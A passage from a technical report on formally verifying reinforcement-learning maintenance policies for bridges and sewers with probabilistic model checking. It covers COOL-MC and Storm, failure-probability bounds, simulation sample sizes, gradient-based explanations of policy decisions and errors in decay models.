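The last entry, the three-year failure probability, is the previous year's 0.004 plus 0.176 × 0.02, or 0.75%. Under a policy that never repairs, the asset is worn with probability 0.34 and failed with probability 0.02 after two years, so the three-year failure probability is 0.02 + 0.34 × 0.1, or 5.4%.

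Working backward from the failure gives the answer for every starting state at once. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ years from state $s$. Under the repair policy,

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_k(\text{good}) &= 0.8\,x_{k-1}(\text{good}) + 0.2\,x_{k-1}(\text{worn}),\\
x_k(\text{worn}) &= 0.9\,x_{k-1}(\text{good}) + 0.08\,x_{k-1}(\text{worn}) + 0.02,
\end{aligned}
$$

and both are 0 for $k = 0$. Three rounds give 0.75% for a good asset and 2.5% for a worn one. An operator whose asset is already worn needs the second number.

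A model checker can also search all possible policies for the lowest and highest failure probability, which for this asset are 0.75% and 5.4%. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used such a search on a model built from about 17,000 patient records to establish what any treatment policy could achieve before examining a trained one. In maintenance, the approver can use the lowest value to see how much of a policy's risk no other policy could have avoided.

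### Stating the requirement in temporal logic

The model checker needs the safety requirement as a formula. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which describes the probability of events over time. The query

$$
P_{=?}\left(\lozenge^{\le 3}\ \textit{failed}\right)
$$

asks for the probability of reaching a state labelled "failed" within three steps, where the diamond stands for "eventually". Replacing "=?" with "≤ 0.01" turns the query into a requirement with a yes or no answer, and the repaired asset meets it. The number is more useful to an approver because it also shows the margin.

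The failure probability depends heavily on the time bound. Without one, the asset fails with probability 1 under either policy, since every year in the worn state carries some risk. Over 20 years, the probability is 6.6% with repairs and 77% without, so the policy that met a 1% limit over three years does not meet it over 20. PCTL tools can also compute the expected time to failure. With repairs it is 280 years, which can make the policy look very safe even though one asset in 15 fails within the first 20 years.

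The length of a step needs checking too. In a study of blood-platelet stocks, Gross reports a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps. Each day in that model takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so the figure covers 100 days. The bridge model stops after 20 yearly steps, so "eventually failed" already means "failed within 20 years".

PCTL can also express conditions on what happens before the failure. The "until" operator, written $U$, requires one condition to hold at every step until another becomes true. For the bridges, $P_{=?}(\neg\textit{budget\_empty}\ U\ \textit{failed})$ is the probability that a bridge fails before the budget first reaches zero. A limit for an individual bridge needs only one extra label, such as one for all states in which bridge 3 is rated 0.

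### How COOL-MC builds the chain

For the three-state asset, fixing the policy meant deleting a line. That doesn't work for a neural network, because its choices are implicit in its weights. COOL-MC, an open-source tool that Gross and three colleagues presented in 2022, instead runs the network on one state after another to get its choice in each.

The tool starts from the initial state, feeds its features to the network and reads off the action. It looks up in the PRISM model which states can follow that action and with what probabilities, and adds them to the chain. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, but doesn't expand states where the answer is already settled, for example because a bridge has failed. Finally, it passes the chain to Storm, an established model checker, which computes the probability.

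COOL-MC only queries the network, so the network's size hardly affects the model checking. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) contrast this approach with methods that analyse the network's internals and scale poorly to networks with many layers. The bridge policy's network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

The other advantage is that the tool never builds states the policy cannot reach. To compute the bridge policy's failure probability, COOL-MC built 27,856 of the full model's 156,579 states (18%) and 227,468 of its 50.9 million transitions (less than 0.5%). The share of transitions is smaller because the policy selects only one of up to 63 affordable actions in each state.

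How much the tool saves depends on the problem. The platelet chain has 5,209 of the full model's 1.7 million states. In a game from the 2022 paper, where the program must avoid two moving obstacles, the policy could reach about 1 million of 1.08 million states. But the chain had only a quarter of the full model's transitions, and Storm could check it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory that could not handle the full model.

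### Results for the three bridges

Gross checked four properties of the trained bridge policy. For each, a search over all policies in the full model gave a lowest attainable probability of zero.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States built | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51 s |
| Any bridge in critical condition (2 or lower) | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20 s |
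| Any bridge in poor condition | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| Budget reaches zero | 0.000117% | 27,033 | 57 s |

The policy's failure probability is 12 times the limit suggested earlier for this network, which allowed a 1% probability that any bridge falls to 2 or lower. Gross describes the failure probability as slightly above the minimum, a comparison that makes the gap look smaller. The checks took little more than two minutes, so an approver could have had this result on the day training ended.

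The table also shows how often the policy keeps a poor bridge from failing. Ratings never skip a level as a bridge deteriorates, so every failure passes through poor and critical first, and dividing the probabilities gives the share of runs that go on from each stage to the next. About a third of the runs with a poor bridge also have a critical one, and 30% of those end in failure. Gross takes the 36.2% as a sign that the policy tolerates moderate deterioration before it intervenes. But one in ten runs with a poor bridge ends in failure, so the intervention often comes too late or not at all.

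Gross interprets the budget result as conservative spending, but this is doubtful because the simulator replaces any action that exceeds the remaining budget with doing nothing. A policy that selects 4 units of work every year would have 6 units left after the first year and 2 after the second. The simulator would then replace its choice with doing nothing until the next reload, so the budget would never reach zero. The combination that the trained policy selects in the most states also uses 4 units. An approver should ask for one more label, covering the states in which the policy selects an action that exceeds the remaining budget, and for the probability of reaching those states.

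Lack of money does not fully explain the failures, because the budget reaches zero in only about one run in a million. In practically every run that ended in failure, the budget could therefore have covered minor maintenance on at least one bridge each year.

An attainable minimum of zero means that the entire 3.55% was avoidable in this environment, but it does not show whether the reward or the training is the problem. Storm could help distinguish the two, because the full model is small enough to compute the policy that maximizes the reward, and then that policy's failure probability. The reward would need rewriting if that probability were also several per cent, whereas a value close to zero would point to the training. Gross does not report this comparison. Splitting the failures by year would be another simple test, since the reward barely penalizes failures in the last years.

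The minimum failure probability of zero is also a reason to recheck the model. It means that some policy is certain to keep all three bridges out of poor condition, which is possible only if some repairs in the model never go wrong. In the three-state example, where a repair can end in failure, no policy has a failure probability below 0.75%.

The 3.55% is an average over networks that start nearly new. For a real network with ratings of, say, 6, 5 and 7, the approver has to change the initial state and rerun the check. The failure probability could be considerably higher, and the policy may have to act in states that were rare or absent in training.

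### Estimating the probability by simulation

Statistical model checking, the alternative to an exact calculation, runs the trained policy through many simulated lifetimes and counts the failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) presents it as an option for models with too many states to build. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, offers a tool that works with any simulator that follows the Gymnasium interface, the common standard in reinforcement learning. The simulator can be a black box, whereas COOL-MC needs every transition probability written out.

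These runs have to be separate from training, because during training the program still takes random actions to explore and the policy keeps changing. Gros and colleagues compared the returns recorded during training with those from dedicated test runs of the same networks, and found that the two mostly lay outside each other's confidence intervals. In their examples, the network saved at the peak of the training curve performed well below the best one available.

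Comparing the policy's decisions with an expert's is no substitute either. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy that copies the expert in every state but one, where it walks into a hole. Its agreement rate is almost perfect, but it fails in most runs if most runs pass through that state.

Suppose that $n$ simulated lifetimes contain no failure. If the true failure probability were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

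$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

About 300 simulated lifetimes without a failure are enough to show a risk below 1%, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a Bayesian method that gives almost the same result. The method treats every failure probability as equally likely at first and updates this belief after each lifetime. After $n$ lifetimes without a failure, the probability that the true risk exceeds $p$ is $(1-p)^{n+1}$, so the two rules differ by one lifetime.

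If exactly one run ends in failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 simulated lifetimes. The approver should fix the number of runs in advance, because a developer who can keep adding runs until the bound falls below the limit has many chances to pass by luck.

The textbook confidence interval is the observed average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If no run fails, the standard deviation and the width of the interval are both zero, so even ten runs without a failure would suggest that failure is impossible. Gros and colleagues include this formula in their tool because it is common, but for safety-critical uses they recommend methods they call sound, whose intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated.

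Sound methods differ widely in how many runs they need. The formula in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ after

$$
n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}
$$

runs, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible results of a run. For a failure probability, $b-a$ is 1. At 95% confidence, an error of one percentage point takes about 18,400 runs, and an error of 0.01 points takes 184 million. The formula holds for any failure probability, including 50%, where estimates vary most, so it demands far more runs than a rare event requires.

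### When to compute and when to simulate

For the three bridges, the exact calculation is better than simulation. It queried the network once for each of 27,856 states, while simulating 30,000 lifetimes of 20 years would require up to 600,000 decisions and give only an upper bound on the failure probability. The advantage grows as events become rarer. Showing by simulation that the budget reaches zero in at most 1.17 runs per million would take about 2.6 million runs in which it never reaches zero.

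Simulation is the better choice when the chain is too large to fit in memory or when nobody can write down its transition probabilities. The 3/n rule does not depend on the number of states, so 30,000 simulated lifetimes without a failure give the same upper bound on the failure probability for 500 pipes as for three bridges, although each lifetime takes longer to simulate. Simulation is also quick when the limit is fairly loose. A policy that fails in 3.55% of runs would produce about 36 failures in 1,000 lifetimes, which is enough to reject it if the limit is 1%.

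Simulation is a useful check on the calculation when both methods are possible. COOL-MC lets developers train a policy in one environment and verify it in a separate PRISM model, without assuming a formal relation between the two. If the bridge policy fails with probability 3.55% in the PRISM model, 10,000 simulated lifetimes in the training environment should include about 355 failures, give or take 36. A count well outside that range means the two models differ or someone checked the wrong network.

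### Policies that act at random

PPO trains a policy that gives each action a probability. The developers can deploy the bridge policy to always take the most likely action or to sample an action from those probabilities, and the failure probability may differ between the two. The original version of COOL-MC always took the most likely action, and Gross's bridge study also treats the policy as deterministic, so the study's results do not apply to a version that samples its actions.

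Gross and Spieker extended the method to random choices in three steps. They build every state that the policy can reach through any action with a probability above zero. They then merge the actions in each state into a single set of transitions, weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it:

$$
Tr_D(s,s') = \sum_{a} Tr(s,a,s')\,\pi(a \mid s).
$$

The result is again a Markov chain, which Storm checks as before.

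Suppose the network repairs a worn asset with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. The yearly failure probability from the worn state is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 2.8%, and the three-year failure probability from the good state is 1.10%. A check that follows only the most likely action would give 0.75%. If the limit is 1%, an approver relying on that check would accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

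In one of Gross and Spieker's benchmarks, a climbing game with falling objects, the collision probability was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities, as the actual policy does. The property had no time limit, so even a small chance of a wrong move at each step could have added up to certainty. Checking the random version took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the deterministic one. In two other environments, both versions gave the same probabilities. A maintenance policy seldom has a reason to act at random after training, so the simplest solution is to deploy the deterministic version and state this in the approval.

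### What the method cannot handle

COOL-MC works only with discrete states and actions. Condition ratings are already discrete, but crack depth and pipe-wall thickness are continuous and have to be divided into classes. Gross argues that a small discrete model is enough for debugging a policy trained in a larger or continuous environment, because faults in the policy's behaviour are likely to show up in both. This is plausible for finding faults, but a failure probability of 0.5% in the simplified model does not establish that it is 0.5% in the larger one, so a passed check is much weaker evidence than a failed one.

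The policy must also be memoryless, meaning it chooses its action from the present state alone. A policy that looks at the last two inspections can still qualify if the model's state includes both, but the model then needs many more states. A recurrent network is harder to accommodate because it carries internal memory from step to step. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool based on Storm to check controllers with a limited number of memory states, but evaluates neural policies with 512 simulations. That may be enough to estimate an average return, but it is weak evidence of safety, since 512 runs without a failure would only show that the risk is below about 0.6%.

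The basic method also does not allow for uncertain ratings. The 2022 version of COOL-MC can partly correct this by grouping neighbouring values of a feature. If inspectors cannot reliably tell a 5 from a 6, the tool includes every action that the network would choose for either rating. Storm then computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities that these actions allow. An approver can compare the highest value with the limit.

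The most serious practical limit is the size of the model. In the obstacle game, Gross and colleagues could check a chain with 1.8 million states and 52 million transitions, but the check failed for one with 3 million states and 89 million transitions. Building the chain took almost all the time. In the larger of the two successful cases, it took 65 minutes, and the check took five.

Each additional bridge multiplies the possible combinations of ratings by ten and roughly doubles the number of states that can follow each one. Extrapolating from the three-bridge chain gives a rough upper estimate of 2.8 million states and 91 million transitions for five bridges, which is about where the tool failed. A computer with more memory might handle another bridge or two, but not the hundreds that a highway agency maintains. If the agency gives each small group of bridges a fixed budget, it can check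 the groups separately and combine the results, provided that the groups decay independently. If the whole network shares one budget, the agency can only estimate the failure probability by simulation.

The calculation is exact only for the model, whatever its size. In the three-state example, if $f$ is the probability that a repair ends in failure and the chance of staying worn remains 0.08, the three-year failure probability is $0.376f$. Raising $f$ from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the result to 1.5%, and a model checker would report either figure with the same precision. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that verification methods traditionally assume exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, which is often unrealistic. The methods they improve replace each probability with an interval estimated from data, and the model checker then returns a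 range. If the operator knows only that $f$ lies between 0.01 and 0.04, the three-year failure probability lies between 0.4% and 1.5%, and whether the policy meets a limit of 1% depends on how often real repairs end in failure.

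## Finding out what drives the policy's decisions

A failure probability of 3.55% is enough to reject the three-bridge policy, but it does not show what to change before the next attempt. The fault could lie in how the policy treats one of the bridges, spends the budget or responds to the approaching end of the simulation, and nobody can tell which from the network's weights. Gross therefore probed the policy in four ways: coarsening an input, ranking the inputs by gradient, labelling each state with the chosen action, and replacing one action with another. The gradients and labels only describe the existing policy, but coarsening an input or replacing an action changes it, so a new model check gives the exact effect on the failure probability.

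### Coarsening an input

To coarsen an input, the approver groups its values and gives the policy one representative value for each group. The bridges still decay according to their exact ratings, and only the policy's input is less precise. COOL-MC then rebuilds the Markov chain and repeats the check.

Gross made the rating of bridge 1 coarser before giving it to the policy, replacing ratings of 0 to 3 with 2, 4 to 6 with 5, and 7 to 9 with 7. The failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%, so this policy does not need the exact rating of bridge 1 to prevent failures.

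Gross concludes that inspectors could rate bridge 1 on three levels, and suggests that the whole model could use three or five levels instead of ten. The test only partly supports this. In the test, every rating landed in the correct group, but an inspector who gives a 7 to a bridge that deserves a 6 puts it in the wrong one. A three-level model would also lose information about decay. It would predict the same decay for a bridge that has just dropped to 6 and one about to drop from 4 to 3, although the second is much closer to failure.

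### Ranking the inputs by gradient

A gradient measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in one input. For each of the seven inputs, Gross averaged the gradient's absolute value over 22,394 reachable states. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives each average multiplied by the input's range.

| Input | Range | Mean gradient | Gradient × range |
|---|---|---|---|
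| Year | 0–20 | 2.53 | 50.6 |
| Year within the budget cycle | 0–3 | 2.41 | 7.2 |
| Condition of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.09 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 0–10 | 1.46 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.28 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.88 | 7.9 |
| Set-up flag | 0–1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |

Gross's conclusion that the two time inputs dominate depends on the inputs' units. One step of the cycle counter is a third of its range, while one rating level is a ninth of the rating scale. If the network receives the raw numbers, adjusting for range moves the cycle counter from second place to sixth. The three bridge conditions share a scale, so their order relative to each other does not change.

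The averages also hide large differences between states. The standard deviation of the year's gradient is 7.9, about three times the mean, which suggests that a small share of states accounts for much of the average.

The policy may choose the same action even when an input with a large gradient changes. The network scores every combination of actions and the policy takes the one with the highest score, so the scores can shift considerably without changing the choice. The set-up flag, for example, records only whether the bridges have received their starting ratings and never changes after that, so it cannot explain any difference between two later decisions. Yet its mean gradient is 72% as large as the one for bridge 3's condition.

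Shuffling an input's values avoids the problem of units. In the platelet study, Gross randomly swapped one input's values between states and checked how often the policy's action changed. The same test would work for the bridges.

### Labelling and replacing actions

COOL-MC can label each state with the action the policy selects there. In the bridge model, Gross found that the policy most often selects minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3, which it does in 33.6% of the 27,856 states. The second most common choice is major maintenance on all three bridges, at 9.0%. The policy selects work on at least one bridge in every state.

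A share of states doesn't measure how much time the policy spends in them, because a state that occurs once in a million lifetimes counts as much as one that occurs in every lifetime. For the platelet policy, Gross computed the expected number of steps before the policy first selects each order size. For one size, it was about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years.

The missing do-nothing label does not rule out years without any maintenance, because the labels record only what the policy selects, and the simulator replaces unaffordable combinations with doing nothing. Gross nevertheless takes the missing label as confirmation that the policy always performs some maintenance.

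Labels become more useful when a query combines them with the condition of a bridge. For example,

$$
P_{=?}\big(\lozenge\,(\textit{cond\_b3} \le 3 \,\wedge\, \textit{no\_work\_b3})\big)
$$

is the probability that bridge 3 at some point is rated 3 or lower and gets no maintenance that year. Running this query for each bridge would reveal neglect directly. Gross does not report it.

COOL-MC tests how much the policy depends on an action by replacing that action with another wherever the policy selects it, then repeating the check without retraining. Gross first replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, which affects 37 of the 63 affordable combinations. The probability that the budget reaches zero rose from about 1 to 22 in a million. Gross does not report the failure probability for this change, which would have been more informative because more major work could either keep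 the bridges in better condition or use up the money too early.

Substituting major maintenance for every bridge replacement left the failure probability at 3.55%. Gross infers that full replacement can be dropped without reducing safety. A simpler explanation is that the policy rarely or never chooses replacement, so the substitution changes almost nothing. This can also be checked from the action labels. Either way, the result applies only to this policy, and a policy that fails less often might need replacements.

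### Telling the policy that the end is near

The bridge reward gives the policy less reason to prevent failures as the simulation nears its end. To find out whether the policy had learned to act on this, Gross changed the year it receives. The simulator counts its 20 years from 0, so the last four are years 16 to 19. Gross replaced 0, 4, 8 and 12 with 16, 1, 5, 9 and 13 with 17, and so on. The policy therefore always received a year from the last four, while the simulation still ran for all 20.

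The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. The bridges, the budget and the decay probabilities were the same in both calculations, so the increase must come from the policy's response to the year. The replacement years also matched the budget cycle counter, so the policy never received contradictory time inputs, such as year 17 with a cycle counter of 0. Gross's test of the cycle counter is weaker in this respect. It fixed the counter at one value while the year advanced, so part of the effect may come from combinations of year and counter that never occurred in training.

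In service, the policy would not face a 7.54% risk over its first 20 years, because it would receive the year numbers for the final four years only during those years. The cutback at the end may add almost nothing to the 20-year risk. Gross notes, without listing figures, that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. If so, a policy that is always told it is in the first four years, and so never cuts back for the end, still fails with a probability of about 3.55%. Most of the failures would then have another cause, and correcting the horizon alone would not bring the policy under a 1% limit.

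The damage from the cutback would appear after year 20, when the owner is left with bridges in worse condition. The 20-year failure probability does not include that damage, so the approver should also ask for the probability that any bridge is in poor condition when the simulation ends.

The action labels suggest that the policy learned the incentive only partly. In the last year that earns a reward, the best choice for three sound bridges is to do nothing to any of them, but the policy never selects that combination of actions.

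### Which year to enter for a network with no end date

Bridges stay in use for more than 20 years, so a highway agency has to decide how to set the year input after that. Letting the counter run past 20 gives the network values outside its training range. Restarting it at 0 every 20 years keeps the input within that range, but the policy then cuts back on maintenance at the end of every period, and the next period starts with bridges in worse condition than the 7 to 9 used in training.

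A third option is to repeat four year numbers far from the end. The drawback of using the first four is that the policy never saw a bridge below 4 in those years, because every bridge started training at 7 or higher and could lose at most one level a year. By year 8, any rating from 1 to 9 can occur, and in year 11 the policy still has eight rewards ahead of it. Repeating years 8 to 11 is therefore a reasonable choice for this network, although serious conditions may have been rare in training even in those years. The approver can check this choice by extending the PRISM model to 40 or 60 years and recomputing the failure probability with the repeated years as input.

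Training a policy without a year input is a cleaner solution. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* plans over 200 years and bases each decision on the bridge's condition alone. It discounts costs at 3% a year, so a cost in year 200 counts for 0.3% of its value and the end of the period hardly matters. With Gross's discount factor of 0.99, that cost would still count for 13%. If the year were removed but episodes still lasted 20 years, the policy could no longer time its cutback, but it would still learn from rewards that stop after year 20, which would make repairs look less worthwhile in every year.

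### The bias toward bridge 1

Gross also ranked the gradients in states where one bridge was rated 3 or lower and the other two were rated 5 or higher. If the policy's decisions depended most on the worst bridge, that bridge's condition should rank first.

| Worst bridge | States | Top-ranked input | Rank of its own condition | Its gradient in these states | Its gradient in all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
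| Bridge 1 | 2,151 | Condition of bridge 1 | 1 | 2.74 | 2.09 |
| Bridge 2 | 2,636 | Condition of bridge 1 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Bridge 3 | 1,796 | Year within the cycle | 6 | 1.23 | 0.88 |

Bridge 1's condition ranks first even when bridge 2 is in the worst shape. When bridge 3 is in the worst shape, its own condition ranks sixth of seven. Gross calls this a structural bias toward bridge 1 and a possible gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3.

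The last two columns seem to weaken the case against bridge 3. The policy becomes more sensitive to bridge 3's condition when that bridge is in trouble, and the condition's low rank comes mainly from high gradients for the time inputs, which are most affected by the choice of units. For bridge 2, sensitivity falls when the bridge is in trouble, which is harder to dismiss.

A policy with a low gradient can also maintain bridges well. A policy that replaces every bridge rated 3 or lower would have a gradient close to zero in these states, because it takes the same action for a 2 as for a 3. The trained policy's most common choice is major maintenance for bridge 3 and minor maintenance for the other two. It may respond less to bridge 3's rating because it spends more on that bridge anyway.

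The sepsis study shows that a policy can rely heavily on one input and still perform well. Gross found that the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states, which suggests that the policy largely continued earlier doses instead of reacting to the patient's condition. Yet under this policy, patients survived with a probability of 87.51%, the highest that any policy could achieve in that model.

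All the bridge results come from a single training run. This does not weaken the findings about the approved network, since the gradients describe that network, but one run cannot show where the bias comes from. If policies trained with ten different seeds all favour bridge 1, the cause is probably the model or the reward, whereas if the favoured bridge varies from run to run, the bias comes from chance in training.

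### Measuring harm instead of attention

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an input's influence on a policy's actions from its influence on their outcomes. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, did not explain outcomes. Gradients don't explain outcomes either, and an approver cares mainly about outcomes.

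The direct check is to compute a separate failure probability for each bridge. This needs three labels, one for each bridge with a rating of 0, and three queries. Because the simulation stops at the first failure, each query gives the probability that its bridge fails first or in the same year as another. The three results must therefore add up to at least 3.55%, so at least one bridge has a failure probability of about 1.18% or more, well over the 0.5% limit suggested earlier. To get the full risk for each bridge, the modeller would have to keep simulating the other two after one fails.

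The bias would be a serious fault if bridge 3 accounted for 3 of the 3.55 points, but if it accounted for only 0.5, the gradient ranking would have pointed to the wrong bridge.

The approver can also test whether the policy uses a bridge's rating. In the platelet study, Gross set all the network's weights for one input to zero and recomputed the probability of running out of stock. Removing the counts of the two freshest groups of platelets raised that probability most. Similarly, the approver could give the policy a constant rating of 7 for bridge 3. If the failure probability barely changed, the policy would be making little use of that rating to prevent failures.

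Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. In the bridge model, the place in the budget cycle follows from the year, so the policy might still work if one is removed but not if both are. Shapley values address this by averaging an input's effect over every combination of the other inputs. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of three parties that hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them form a majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so the calculation would take about two hours at 51 seconds per check. Gross's checks with a fixed cycle counter took 30 to 42 minutes each, and at that rate it would take about three to four days.

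### From a finding to a repair

Gross proposes a cycle of training, verifying, explaining, refining and verifying again, but does not report a repaired policy. He suggests two changes to address the bias toward bridge 1.

One option is to add a penalty for the worst bridge, for example by deducting more from each year's reward as the lowest rating falls. Training then directly rewards the policy for maintaining whichever bridge is in the worst condition. Because this changes the reward, the audit has to start again, including the test for needless work.

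The other is an architecture that treats the bridges alike. A small network, with the same weights for every bridge, would process each bridge's rating together with the budget and a summary of the other bridges. Swapping the ratings of two bridges would then swap their actions, so a preference for bridge 1 could not arise by accident. However, Gross describes the three bridges as dissimilar. If they decay at different rates, the policy should treat them differently, and the network needs each bridge's decay rate as an extra input.

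Gross would count the repair as successful if each bridge's own condition ranked first whenever that bridge was the worst. This is a poor target because the policy that replaces every bridge rated 3 or lower would fail it. Each bridge's failure probability is a better target, and when one is too high, the gradients can help the developers find the cause.

Retraining produces a new network, and the old network's results don't carry over to it. The approver should repeat the whole set of checks: the failure probability for the network and for each bridge, the queries for neglected bridges, and the end-of-horizon test if the policy still takes the year as an input. This takes minutes, except for the checks with altered inputs, which are slower. If developers train ten policies and keep the best one, the exact calculation prevents lucky simulation runs from affecting their choice. But they are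 still choosing the policy that best suits this model, which may not be the best one for the real bridges.

### Do the faults carry over to other environments?

Gross recommends debugging in a small model because he thinks faults such as the bias and the end-of-horizon cutback are properties of the policy and may carry over to similar environments.

This is partly right. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. If it cuts back on maintenance in year 17 with ratings of 5, 6 and 7, it will do the same on real bridges. But how often such states occur and what effect the cutback has depend on the environment. The rise from 3.55% to 7.54% depends on the assumed decay probabilities, and faster decay could make it larger or smaller. The gradient rankings could change too, because they are averages over the states that occur in this model.

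A fault that is harmless in the model can also cause harm outside it. Gross raises this concern about the sepsis policy, since the previous dose and the patient's condition are linked in the training model but may not be elsewhere. The bridge study does not test a second environment, so the claim remains a hypothesis. An easy first step would be to change the decay probabilities and repeat the end-of-horizon test. An approver can reasonably treat a fault found in the small model as a reason to look for it in a larger one.

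### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to train a policy that needs less explanation. *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Offshore Wind Farm Maintenance Planning* (Borsotti, Jiang and Negenborn) describes a system for aircraft engines in which a statistical model estimates the engine's health and a trained policy then chooses the repair. It performed about as well as a policy trained directly on the sensor data, and engineers could trace each decision to a health estimate, though they would still have to check that the estimate was right.

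*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* goes further and reduces the policy to a single rule. The study trained a decision tree with gradual transitions, sharpened the transitions during training, and removed branches that had no effect. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the shares of a bridge's steel girders in the best and second-best condition, the result was to repair if

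$$
5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0,
$$

and otherwise to carry out routine maintenance. In 1,000 test runs, the rule had an average life-cycle cost of 1,594, compared with 1,541 for a neural network, a difference of 3.5%.

Because $s_2$ has so little weight in the rule, the threshold for $s_1$ always lies between 68% and 71%, so the policy repairs a bridge when less than about 70% of its girders are in the best condition. According to the study's summary, routine maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best. But under the formula, the policy repairs a bridge with 50% of its girders in the best condition and 30% in the second-best. A reader can find this discrepancy with a calculator, but it would be much harder to spot in a network with thousands of weights.

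The rule also shows that the policy never orders rehabilitation or replacement, even for a bridge whose girders are all in the worst condition. The study tested an added instruction to rehabilitate any bridge with more than 10% of its girders in that condition, and the average cost was 1,561, compared with 1,591 without it. That difference is about one standard error if the two tests used different random starting conditions, so it may be chance, but the instruction did not make the policy noticeably more expensive. The comparison covers only cost, so an approver would still need the failure probability of the rule with and without the instruction.

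## Checking the simulator against the real assets

Every check so far has taken the simulator's probabilities as given. If they are wrong, an acceptable policy can become unacceptable without any change to its network. Suppose that a repair in the three-state example really ends in failure with probability 0.04 instead of 0.02, and leaves the asset worn with probability 0.06 instead of 0.08. The asset is worn with probability 0.2 after one year and 0.172 after two, so the three-year failure probability is

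$$
0.2 \times 0.04 + 0.172 \times 0.04 = 1.49\%
$$

instead of 0.75%. Over 20 years it rises from 6.6% to 12.7%. An owner who had carried out 50 such repairs would expect one failure at the assumed rate and two at the real one, so everyday experience would not expose the error.

Engineers call the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real assets behave the simulation gap.

### Where a maintenance simulator can be wrong

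| Part of the simulator | Typical error | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates | The yearly risk is the same at every age, although old assets decay faster | Repeated inspections of the same assets, with their ages |
| Effect of repairs | Every repair succeeds | Inspections just before and after each repair, and faults in the months that follow |
| Dependence between assets | Assets decay independently, although they share soil, traffic or a contractor | Dates and places of failures, to see whether they cluster |
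| Inspection error | The policy receives the exact condition | Independent ratings of the same asset by two inspectors, or a detailed examination after a routine one |
| Load and climate | Past rates continue | Traffic, weight and weather records for the years in which decay rates changed |

Dependence between failures is easy to overlook because it can leave the average unchanged. If each of 1,000 pipes has a 1% chance of failing, the average is ten failures. The average is also ten if there is a 90% chance that no pipes fail and a 10% chance of, say, a very wet decade in which each pipe has a 10% chance of failing. But in that decade about 100 pipes would fail, and the owner would have budgeted for only ten.

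### Why maintained assets reveal little about late decay

Owners usually repair assets before they fail, so their records contain many transitions from good to fair and few from poor to failed. Gross made up some values in the three-bridge model, including the decay probabilities for ratings below 4, which determine how often a neglected bridge fails.

The few assets that stay in poor condition are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 bridges have a rating of 4. Twenty of them decay fast, with a 30% chance of dropping a level this year, and the other 80 have a 5% chance, so the average is 10%. If engineers recognize the fast ones and repair them first, an analyst who counts drops among the unrepaired bridges will get 5%. In a simulator with that rate, waiting looks half as risky as it is, and a policy trained there may learn to wait on all 100 bridges, including the 20 that engineers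 would have repaired.

The records can also make deterioration look faster than it is if they cover only assets that needed work. The most useful records come from assets that went without repair for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as a budget freeze or a delayed permit. Owners can also examine assets they are about to demolish, or pool their failure records with other owners.

### Three decay curves for the same sewers

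Even with plenty of inspections, analysts have to choose a formula for decay. *Maintenance Strategies for Sewer Pipes with Multi-State Degradation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jimenez-Roa, Simão and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this choice affects the trained policy. It uses inspections from Breda in the Netherlands, which has 25,727 sewer pipes totalling 1,052 km. Its decay models cover surface damage in concrete pipes that carry mixed or waste water, which make up 37.1% of the network. Damage has five levels of severity, and a pipe can fail from any of them.

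The models differ in the hazard $\lambda(t)$, the rate at which a pipe of age $t$ moves to a worse level:

$$
\lambda_{\text{exponential}} = \epsilon, \qquad
\lambda_{\text{Gompertz}} = \alpha\beta e^{\beta t}, \qquad
\lambda_{\text{Weibull}} = \frac{\rho}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\rho-1}.
$$

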